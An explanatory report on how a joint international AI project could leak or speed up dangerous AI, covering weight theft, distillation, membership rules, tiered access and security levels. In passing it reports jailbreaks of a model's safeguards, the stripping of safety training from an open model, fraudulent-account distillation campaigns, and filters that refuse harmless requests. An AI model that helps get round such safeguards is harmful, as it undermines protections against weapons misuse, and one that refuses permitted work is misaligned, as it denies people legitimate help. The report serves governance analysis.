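# The risk that a joint international AI project spreads or speeds up dangerous AI

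## What is a joint AI project, and why might it spread what it builds?

A joint AI project is an organisation in which several states pool money, computing power and researchers to build or study advanced AI. Proponents usually cite CERN (the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva), ITER (the experimental fusion reactor that a group of governments is building in southern France) or Intelsat (the satellite organisation that governments set up in 1964) as a precedent. One reason to pool resources is that the cost of developing a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, grows 3.5-fold each year, according to *Frontier AI initiative* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also makes a political case, arguing that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but a group of them might keep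 some independence.

A joint AI project with many members gives many governments a claim on what it builds and many staff access to it. Critics worry that the project could pass dangerous capabilities to its own members, lose them to thieves, or create dangerous systems sooner than they would otherwise arrive.

### Why nobody can call back a copied model

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Producing the weights takes vast quantities of chips, electricity and skilled work, but copying them takes about as much effort as copying any other very large file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it can use the model for any purpose and train it further, for instance so that it no longer refuses to help with weapons.

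Developers who want to keep control therefore keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send in questions through an interface, often called an API. This is the simplest form of structured access, which means letting people use or study a model under controlled conditions without handing over its weights. The developer can log what users do, block an account, repair a flaw or withdraw the model. Once a copy of the weights is out, the developer can do none of this to the copy, and no one can be sure how many further copies exist. Inspectors can check for stolen uranium by weighing what remains, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find.

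### Projects that build, projects that share, projects that study safety

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), by eleven authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, is an early detailed treatment of the spread problem. It lists eight functions for the international bodies that advanced AI might require. Three of them describe joint projects as defined above: developing frontier AI, distributing access to it, and conducting safety research.

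A project that builds frontier models creates new weights and has to guard them. A project that distributes access may not train any models. It can buy or license existing ones and provide access to them for researchers, firms or ministries that would otherwise go without. The European Union's RAISE scheme is close to this second type. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Mistral and Nvidia are among the companies that have made commitments, and that contributors may offer scientists resources including advanced models and computing capacity. A safety project borrows models from their developers to learn how to make them reliable and hard to misuse.

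Real organisations will not fit neatly into these categories. Ho and colleagues expect that a body which develops and distributes models would also do safety research, and could become a leading centre for it. Among later proposals, an "Intelsat for AGI" would be a shared venture to build artificial general intelligence, while the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would have a body devoted to safety build advanced AI.

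Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory with more than €1 billion in initial funding, on 2 December 2026 (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026). It should start work on frontier models in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). Other schemes pool less. Canada is to join the European supercomputer programme (McLauchlan, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, 2026), and the European Commission has opened an EU-wide competition to fund a single project that will train a frontier model (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026).

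EFAI shows that the question of spread comes up early in a joint project. Its members plan to contribute 100 million hours of GPU time a year for five years (GPUs are the chips that train AI models), equivalent to roughly 11,400 chips running day and night. The founders also promise open science. A laboratory that publishes its methods spreads them deliberately, even if it doesn't publish model weights, and whether this is welcome depends on what the methods can do. In a briefing on a Frontier AI Initiative that France, Germany and the Commission were then planning, CFG expected such a body to take on dual-use work (work with both beneficial and harmful uses) and warned that the results would attract espionage and theft. It also recommended bringing in partners from Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Both the warning and the recommendation are sensible, but adding partners makes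 theft harder to prevent, since each one brings more people and systems to secure.

### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Ho and colleagues imagine a single institution, the Frontier AI Collaborative, that would both build AI systems and distribute them. It would be a partnership of states and companies, and could either develop systems or contract with existing developers for access. They draw on precedents including Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Atomic Development Authority, which diplomats proposed after the Second World War but never created.

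The Collaborative could have two purposes. One is to bring AI to people the market serves badly. Commercial systems may lack their languages, reflect other people's values, or be too expensive. Firms also withhold deep access to their models, partly to stop rivals from imitating them, which blocks socially valuable uses. But a Collaborative that gave its members this access would also remove a barrier to imitation.

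The other purpose, which the paper calls more speculative, is political. States might accept stricter regulation, or limits on military AI, in return for membership and the technology that comes with it. A technically strong neutral coalition could make an AI race less dangerous, because falling behind would matter less. The Collaborative could also use its models for defence, by repairing security flaws in critical infrastructure, detecting disinformation campaigns or checking compliance with AI rules. The paper suggests this would help most if many actors can afford to train dangerous models. It cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years.

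Either purpose requires the Collaborative to put powerful AI, or control over it, into many hands. According to Ho and colleagues, whether that spreads danger depends on whether the most powerful systems are general-purpose, dual-use and easy to proliferate. A narrow model that recognises crop diseases could go to every agriculture ministry without much worry. A general model that writes software and reasons about chemistry has harmful uses as well as helpful ones, and it is hard to share only the helpful ones. Ho and colleagues give two reasons to expect easy proliferation: outsiders can imitate a model that many people use, and thieves can attack the chain of machines through which an organisation delivers it.

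The project could share only weaker models. This may work for a project meant to spread benefits, though the models would be less useful. It works much less well for defence, because a system able to protect against dangerous AI has to be highly capable itself. A model that can find a flaw in a power grid's software for engineers to repair can also find it for an attacker. Ho and colleagues extend this point to the underlying source code and algorithms, since developers would probably derive the defensive tool from a powerful general model. The Collaborative could run such a system itself and send its members only the finished repairs. Far fewer people would then have access to the model, though its weights would still be worth stealing.

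Their remedies begin with a clear mandate. Before there is anything to share, members would need to understand the risks of present and future models and accept the resulting limits on distribution and security requirements, including limits on what they themselves receive. They think only members who understand this would apply the controls consistently. That seems right, because a government that joined expecting a copy of the model will see every restriction as a broken promise. The most concrete control they name is a restriction on moving the Collaborative's weights, so that a member could use a model without holding a copy.

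They add two ways of choosing members. The Collaborative may have to exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or it could make participation in a governance regime a condition of entry. Exclusion depends on predicting how a state will behave, but a government can change its aims after it joins, and expelling it would not recover any weights it had already copied. Conditional membership has to protect the technology while also using access to it to attract states to the regime. Only powerful technology would attract them, and that is the technology the condition is meant to protect.

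Ho and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Collaborative would be a viable home for legitimately controlled technology. They say this depends on balancing the need to build systems strong enough to improve international stability against the need to manage the proliferation of dangerous ones. They also doubt the benefits, because many societies lack the education, infrastructure and local businesses to benefit from AI. Access alone might therefore achieve little, and other kinds of development aid might do more.

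### The AI Safety Project

A body that only studies safety looks less risky, because it has no frontier model of its own to lose. Ho and colleagues modelled their AI Safety Project on CERN and ITER, though they did not think it had to be intergovernmental. The world's leading experts and strong engineers would work there on making advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse, with large computing resources. The project would get its models through agreements with leading developers.

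That dependence on other people's models reopens the problem. Useful research requires access, and access gives participants three ways to carry something out:

- They could copy the weights illegally and leave with the complete model.
- They could clone the model through its outputs, by collecting its answers to a great many questions and training another model on them. Specialists call this distillation. Ho and colleagues cite Alpaca, which Stanford researchers trained in March 2023 on the answers of an OpenAI model.
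- They could learn how to rebuild the model, by working out its architecture (the design of the network) or how its developers trained it.

The recipient needs different resources for each route. A thief with the weights needs only enough chips to run them. Cloning requires a reasonably good model to start from, and may transfer only some of the original's abilities. Someone who knows only the design must still pay for training, so this knowledge is most useful to states and companies that already own large computing centres. It is also the hardest to guard, because a researcher can take it home without copying any files.

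Developers also have their own reason to worry about leaks, because their weights and methods are the core of their business. Ho and colleagues expect that this could make it difficult to negotiate adequate access to the models. The project's security would therefore determine whether it gets any models worth studying, as well as how much it leaks.

The paper suggests restricting membership and adding information security to keep weights and methods from leaking. The security measures are separated information, structured access and internal review. If each team sees only the part of a system it needs, no single participant learns how to build the whole. Structured access lets researchers run experiments on a model without taking a copy. With internal review, colleagues inside the project could check results that would be unsafe to publish in full. The paper says these measures may meaningfully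 reduce the risk while still allowing enough scientific scrutiny.

Each measure weakens part of the project's original appeal. The project is meant to help researchers share information more closely, but separating teams makes that harder. It is also meant to have broad membership in the long run, so that governments around the world recognise its findings, but the security plan restricts membership. Another way the project could spread what it builds appears only in a footnote, not among the paper's listed risks. To encourage states to join, the project could let members jointly own its commercially valuable innovations or license them cheaply. If one of those innovations made AI systems more capable, the project would be deliberately spreading that capability.

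Their most practical idea is to match access to the type of research. Teams can work effectively through an interface when they develop evaluations, which test what a model can do, or red-teaming procedures, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, requires access to the weights and architecture, but it may not require the newest models, which the authors consider the most sensitive.

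An interface prevents researchers from getting the weights and hides much of the design. Users can still collect outputs, so the risk of cloning remains unless the operator also limits and monitors use. Giving interpretability researchers an older model still risks a leak of the weights, but is meant to reduce the resulting loss. Ho and colleagues observe elsewhere in the paper that models at the frontier a year earlier had become outdated and widely available, which supports this approach. However, what researchers learn from an older model may not hold for the newer, more dangerous one if it behaves differently.

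The paper also leaves open whether the AI Safety Project would be the best way to pursue safety research, because of doubts about model access and staffing. Safety researchers may do their best work close to the people who build frontier systems, and a large international project could draw them away from the companies where their advice is needed. The paper suggests that dual appointments might reduce that loss by letting researchers keep their company posts while they work for the project.

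## How much would pooling add to the spread of dangerous AI?

A joint project can leak in the three ways that Ho and colleagues describe, but so can a company or a national laboratory. Only the extra spread counts against pooling, which is the chance that a dangerous model gets out if states build together minus the chance that one gets out if they don't. Estimating this difference requires judging what the members would have built alone and how quickly comparable models reach the public from developers outside the project.

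### A worked example

Suppose that each state with access to a model has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of leaking it in any year, and that a leak in one state doesn't change the chance of a leak in another. If p is the yearly chance for each state and n is the number of states, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. That is 2% for one state, about 17% for nine, and about 42% for 27, the number of states in the European Union.

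How much of the 17% is due to pooling depends on what the nine states would have done without it. If all nine would have run national projects at 2% each, the figure would still be 17%, and pooling would add nothing. If only two would have built a comparable model, the figure would be 4%, and pooling would add 13 percentage points.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Yearly chance of at least one leak |
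|---|---|
| Two national projects | 4% |
| Nine national projects | 17% |
| Joint project with nine members | 17% |
| The same, while two members also run national projects | 20% |
| Joint project with nine members, each at 0.5% because of stricter security | 4% |
| Joint project with 27 members | 42% |

A theft from the joint project may do more harm than an equally likely theft from a national one, because nine states that pool their chips can train a stronger model than any of them could alone.

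The formula also wrongly treats leaks as independent. If all nine members run the model on the same software, one flaw exposes them all. Taken alone, this lowers the chance of at least one leak, because leaks cluster in the same years. But a joint project also has its own data centre and staff, which add to the members' risks. A more valuable model also attracts more capable thieves, so 2% per member may be too low for a pooled model even if it was right for the national ones.

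The risk also differs between members. Suppose eight of them carry a 1% risk and the ninth carries 10%. The average is still 2% and the total is still 17%, but without the ninth member the total falls to about 8%. A member's risk also depends on its kind of access, since a ministry that only sends questions through an interface doesn't hold a copy of the weights that it could lose.

Where recipients do hold full copies, 2% can be far too optimistic. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*, users had posted them on several websites in breach of the licence. Meta had screened the applicants but could not control the files once it had shared them.

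### Would the members otherwise build their own?

In 2025, a reader of the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal objected that preventing spread in a multilateral project would be hard, if not impossible, and that this alone could make the project undesirable however strong the other arguments for it. One of the proposal's authors conceded that the issue was important but questioned whether all spread is bad, since some could keep power from concentrating in a few hands. The author added that states in a joint project lose their reason to develop their own frontier models, and perhaps to release them openly. The author also listed precautions, such as limited membership.

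The point about power is reasonable, but it only supports sharing with chosen partners under agreed rules. A theft gives the model to whoever steals it, which could be a government that already has too much power.

The point about incentives matters more because it compares nine national projects with one joint project. But if Brookings is right that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, few members of a middle-power project would have built a frontier model by themselves, and the realistic comparison is closer to two national projects than to nine. Proponents usually argue that members need the project because they could never build such a model alone, so they can't easily also argue that it adds no risk because members would have built one anyway. They could say that members would have built weaker models and published the weights. That is plausible, but pooling would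 then replace the spread of weaker models with the risk that a stronger one spreads.

Members also might not stop their other work. If both EFAI and the winner of the European Commission's competition go ahead, Europe will have two frontier efforts to guard.

Even members who kept the bargain would have limited influence on open releases, because the strongest open models come from other countries. In early December 2026 the leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) came from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the leading American one came from Amazon. A project of European states and their partners would give neither company a reason to stop releasing weights. A project that included the United States and China might, but it would also bring in the two states with the most to gain from each other's methods.

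### How quickly capabilities spread already

If anyone can download a similar model a few months later, someone who steals the joint project's model gets a head start of a few months. That head start is therefore a rough measure of what good security can protect.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open-weight model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Several flagship releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at launch: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Amazon's Ergo by 175. The smallest recent gap was for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 reached the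 same score.

The gap grows again until the next open release. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the newest closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 to Kimi's 337. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

Other measures give similar or longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they can see. If so, estimates based on public tests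 make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

Models' dangerous skills matter more to the spread of dangerous AI than their average ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI compared models on cybersecurity tests. They found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the frontier. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and the comparison came out before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

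The lag has not shrunk steadily. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that put open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. The upper end of that range is above all the newer figures, but the lower end overlaps with them. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

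If a joint project's best model only matches what companies already sell, a thief who takes it on the first day gains perhaps four months of general capability, or six to seven months in cybersecurity. A thief who takes it three months later gains correspondingly less. If the project keeps a private model six months ahead of anything on sale, the gain in general capability rises to about ten months, which is the original four plus the six-month lead. Theft would therefore add little to the spread of weights if the project trails the frontier, but could add a lot if it leads. EFAI will start behind the frontier and hopes to catch up.

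A few months may still matter. Software companies need time to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and an attacker who has the model before they finish can exploit the flaws that remain.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of one developer's restraint

The lag also depends on what developers choose to release. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from two stages of its training but kept general programming tasks. The company said it wanted to avoid advancing the state of the art in hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

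Moonshot then tested the effect on tasks that involve exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81%. The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, but the released model still scored almost 48 points higher than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, fairly calls 81% a high figure for a model that anyone will be able to download. Moonshot also can't stop users from retraining the model to restore what it removed.

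Moonshot's defence concerns how much its release adds to the spread of dangerous AI. The company says its model lags behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders, such as teams that check old software for flaws. By its count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. Had Moonshot withheld its model, attackers could have turned to DeepSeek's. But every developer can make this argument by pointing to the others, and freely available hacking ability rises even though each developer adds almost nothing. A joint project that defended its releases this way would deserve the same suspicion.

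Governments may slow the open releases. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities. If such rules prevented the open release of the strongest Chinese models, open models would lag further behind the frontier, and a leak from a joint project would matter more. The low estimate of added risk holds only as long as other developers keep releasing strong models openly.

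### Copying through an interface

Closed models also spread, through distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting the abilities of its Claude models on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and it acknowledges that developers commonly and legitimately distill their own models. According to Forkast, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later alleged that Moonshot had also covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model.

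Copying of this kind may transfer only some of a model's abilities. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, though ahead of an earlier open-weight rival. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. The institutes also found that the model's safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks, which raises the worry that the abilities that do transfer can arrive without the original model's protections.

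If Anthropic's figures are right, anyone who can open enough accounts with a commercial developer can try distillation without a joint project. A project that only bought access to models already on sale would therefore add few opportunities, but one that gave outside researchers access to a model no company sells would create a new one. A project with 27 member governments would also have many legitimate users, which could make a large distillation campaign hard to detect.

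### What happened with nuclear technology

States have pooled dual-use technology before, and one of the best-known thefts in the history of nuclear weapons came from one such project. In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop gas centrifuges together, which led to the company Urenco. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or, if run for longer, material for bombs.

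Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm and subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, in 1972. He gained access to the enrichment plant at Almelo, and in 1974 his work included translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, knowing the designs and which firms supplied the parts. Pakistan used this knowledge to build an enrichment programme and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

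Khan might have stolen Dutch centrifuge designs without any joint venture, since the Netherlands had a centrifuge programme before the agreement. Pakistan's first production centrifuge derived from a Dutch design. Its more advanced successor derived from a German one, which Khan reached through FDO, a contractor in the Netherlands, because the partners were sharing their work. Pooling therefore let a weakness in one member's supply chain expose another member's technology. Critics fear the same could happen with AI, and a formula that counts only governments would leave out contractors such as FDO.

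One theft cannot show how often cooperation leads to proliferation. *Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, examines more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. After allowing for other influences, Fuhrmann found that states that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially when they also faced military threats. The link held even for help that suppliers regard as harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

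This kind of correlation may not show that civilian help leads to weapons programmes, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for such help. Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor debated the finding with Fuhrmann in the journal *International Security* in 2010. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) emphasised sensitive assistance, meaning help with weapon designs or with plants that produce bomb material. On that view, the content of the help matters more than the number of agreements. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states which received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle from the International Atomic Energy Agency were more likely to pursue weapons, so the association held even when assistance came through a multilateral organisation.

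In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found, more reassuringly, that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than states without them. The programmes increase a state's technical capacity, but they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give the state more to lose from sanctions. This result is compatible with Fuhrmann's, because Fuhrmann examined cooperation agreements, and a state can sign many of those without ever building a power station. Together, the studies give more reason to worry about which technology a project shares, and with whom, than to assume that cooperation generally spreads weapons.

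Like centrifuge designs, model weights are information that one insider can copy and carry away. According to Forkast, the weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Stolen weights are ready to run, whereas Pakistan needed years of engineering, specialised parts from foreign suppliers, and uranium before Khan's designs produced anything useful for a bomb. In this respect, centrifuge designs are more like knowledge of a model's architecture and training methods.

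Stolen weights lose their value faster than stolen centrifuge designs. Iran's basic centrifuge descends from a Dutch design of the 1970s and was still enriching uranium decades later, whereas open-weight models now overtake a stolen frontier model within months. A state can exploit stolen weights sooner than a stolen centrifuge design, but a single theft gives it a shorter advantage. Training methods may stay useful for longer, because a state can apply them to its next model.

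Miller's reassuring mechanism applies only partly to AI. Membership of a joint project could make a state's secret AI work easier to notice, and the threat of losing access could discourage misuse. But that threat works only while the project can withdraw what it provides, as a supplier can stop delivering reactor fuel. A member that already has the model weights would lose much less if the project cut it off.

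## Can membership rules, limited access and security contain the models?

The designers of a joint project can choose which states to admit, limit what members can do with a model, and make the weights hard to steal.

### Which states to admit

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a detailed plan for an "Intelsat for AGI". Its nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries, which share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four countries that matter to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other governments, including China's, could join later by buying equity and accepting the rules. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

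Countries that stay outside the project but agree not to train frontier models would be "in good standing". They would receive cheap, restricted access through an interface, a share of the equity, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. All other outside countries would lose AI-related trade with members. The benefits are partly meant to give outsiders less reason to steal weights or cut corners on safety.

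In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and Western companies. It would exclude adversaries because of the risk of espionage and theft. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner states are divided into three tiers by how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get access. The United States would probably make the decisions after consulting the others.

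The European plan has a larger founding group. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes starting with the states of the EU and the European Economic Area plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, which could mean 33 states. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would get cloud services and less sensitive research. A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its vote, its access to sensitive technology or, in serious cases, its membership.

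These rules close the official routes by which an untrusted government could obtain a model, but they do little to stop spies. Belfield discusses Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who passed secrets of the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, to the Soviet Union. An all-American project would have excluded Fuchs but would still have leaked, because several of the other atomic spies were Americans.

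The European plan's tiers also give little protection against its founders, who would presumably all be full members. *CERN for AI*, an earlier report from the same think tank by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, would require governments to meet strict cybersecurity standards before they receive the sensitive research. This test is more useful because a friendly government may still run insecure computers.

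Narrow membership has a political drawback. Forethought concedes that the founding group it proposes is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that a broader one may not be feasible. Belfield ranks an allied project as more legitimate than private or national ones, but the ranking does not include a project open to every state.

Exclusion also gives the strongest rivals a reason to attack the project. Belfield expects that a state that cannot win the race might accept American dominance, seek an agreement or turn to coercion, including espionage and cyberattacks. The project could try to reassure such a state by sharing redacted risk assessments. Offering interface access, as Forethought proposes, might also help, but probably more with countries that have no AI industry than with China. Chinese developers already publish models a few months behind the frontier,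 and China would have to give up frontier training in return for restricted use of someone else's model.

### What members may do with a model

After a state joins, the project must still decide how much access to give it. Petropoulos and colleagues would base access on how dangerous each model is. The project would publish the weights of its early models, license the weights of riskier ones to qualified firms, and run the most dangerous models only on its own machines.

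Belfield leaves open whether members should use the model through an interface or receive its weights. With the weights, licensed organisations in each country could run the model closer to their users and adapt it to local needs. He compares this to a central plant that supplies uranium fuel to inspected power stations. Inspectors would check that licensees do not copy the model or retrain it for dangerous tasks. Both checks would be harder than accounting for uranium. Each licence also creates another place from which someone can steal the whole model.

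Anthropic already gives different users different permissions without giving any of them the weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. A joint project could do the same for its members. It could keep control of one set of weights and still give a national cybersecurity agency wider permissions than a ministry of education.

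The safeguards are needed to prevent serious misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the preceding version, judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards).

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July 2026 that the two models had returned after a jailbreak prompted US export controls. Anthropic's new filter blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but attackers can try again. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Interface access helps because the operator can notice repeated attempts and close the account.

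Filters also stop people with good reasons to ask. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5.1 would refuse some harmless requests, because it wanted a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A project whose members include health ministries and universities would also face complaints about false alarms, and each member could press for an exception.

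The export controls also show why members may dislike depending on an interface. The government of the country that hosts a model can restrict access for its own reasons, even if the project's other members object. Belfield would put the partnership's computing clusters in the United States, so allied governments would have reason to ask for their own copies of the models as insurance. To persuade them to accept access without copies, the project would need to credibly guarantee that access would continue, and the risk of distillation would remain even then.

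### Publishing weights late

Another option is to keep the weights private until other models surpass them, and then publish them. Researchers and small firms would eventually get the benefits of an open model, and a thief or a hostile state would gain less than if the weights had been published immediately.

The risk of publishing a model depends largely on whether the project waits for its own next model or for an equally capable open-weight model from someone else. Suppose the project's current model scores 340 on a test of dangerous skills and the best open-weight model scores 320 (both figures are invented). If the project publishes its current model as soon as the next one is ready, it raises the best score available to everyone by 20 points. If it waits until someone else's open-weight model reaches 340, publication adds almost nothing to the spread of those skills. The second rule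 is safer but removes much of the benefit of publishing.

There are few recent examples of developers delaying a release for long. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares five releases. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days. The developers of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss released the weights on the day they announced the models. The paper also points out that not everyone can use a model once it is published, since a small hospital may lack the memory, chips or engineers to run a large one. The first to benefit from a late release may therefore be organisations that already have a data centre, including those of rival states.

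Publication also ends the developer's control over safeguards. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Belfield wrote with Sastry and others, cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. As the computing power needed for a given ability falls, others will find it easier each year to match an old model, whether or not the project publishes it.

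Delaying a model's release works best when safety depends on defenders having a better model than attackers. Defenders with a newer model may already have repaired the software flaws that the old one can find. Delay works less well for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, since a better model elsewhere does not make the pathogen harmless. A late-release rule therefore also needs a limit on how dangerous a released model can be, even when newer models exist. Özcan and colleagues recommend basing release on demonstrated safety and the risks in context, a test that a model's age alone would not satisfy.

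### How well a joint project could guard its weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels by the strongest attackers that a system can probably stop. Juijn and colleagues list these levels with a rough budget for each kind of attack.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | $10,000 |
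| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by those agencies | $1 billion |

In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company met SL3. Companies have had two years to improve since then, but his reasons for doubting that they would reach SL4 or SL5 voluntarily still apply. Many secure government sites require staff to be citizens and to have no close relatives in hostile states who could make them vulnerable to blackmail. Officials ask about their finances, drug use and sex lives. People work in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones, and may need permission to attend a conference abroad. A company that imposed these rules alone would lose researchers to competitors that did not, and would fall behind them.

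The European plan shows how hard it is to choose a security level. Juijn and colleagues would put most research at SL1 or SL2 and sensitive work at SL3 or SL4. They expect a project with a budget of several billion euros to attract attackers from the third and fourth rows of the table, but they make SL3 the immediate priority for protecting models. By RAND's definitions, SL3 is not enough to stop attackers in the fourth row. The plan allows the project to raise its security later, as the models become more valuable, but an upgrade would not protect weights that had already been stolen.

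The effect of pooling on security may depend on the alternative. Forethought argues that a joint project could be harder to secure than a purely American government project because it involves more actors, but could be more secure than private companies because governments would be more involved. Belfield likewise ranks national projects first on security, his allied partnership second and private companies last. His ranking is a judgement about institutions, and he gives no measured rates of theft.

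The ranking is plausible if one capable agency runs security to a single standard, as in Belfield's plan, where the American security services would guard clusters on American soil. It is less plausible if each member guards its own copy. In the earlier example with invented figures, each of nine members had to cut its yearly risk from 2% to 0.5% just to match two national projects. Companies would also remain a security risk, because both Forethought and Belfield rely on them to help develop the models. Urenco's experience suggests that the companies' contractors need as much scrutiny as the companies themselves.

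Strict rules are also hard to apply to a multinational staff. If the project required every researcher to hold the host country's passport, it would exclude the partners it set out to include. It would therefore have to accept other members' background checks, and a spy could apply through the member with the weakest ones. Secrecy also makes errors harder to notice, because fewer people can see the evidence. Belfield illustrates this with the American panics over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" during the Cold War.

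### Splitting the key among the founders

Ordinary security keeps outsiders away from the weights, but Forethought also worries that the United States might build AGI with its partners and then take sole control. So, if technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts among the founders, so that two-thirds of the founders must agree before anyone can decrypt the model.

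Threshold secret sharing is a standard way to do this. The project encrypts the weights with a short key and splits the key into shares for the founders, so no founder has to store a piece of the weights file. A simple example with three holders, any two of whom can recover the key, shows how the method hides the key in a polynomial.

Let the secret be 7. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a random slope, here 3, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The three shares are:

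- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

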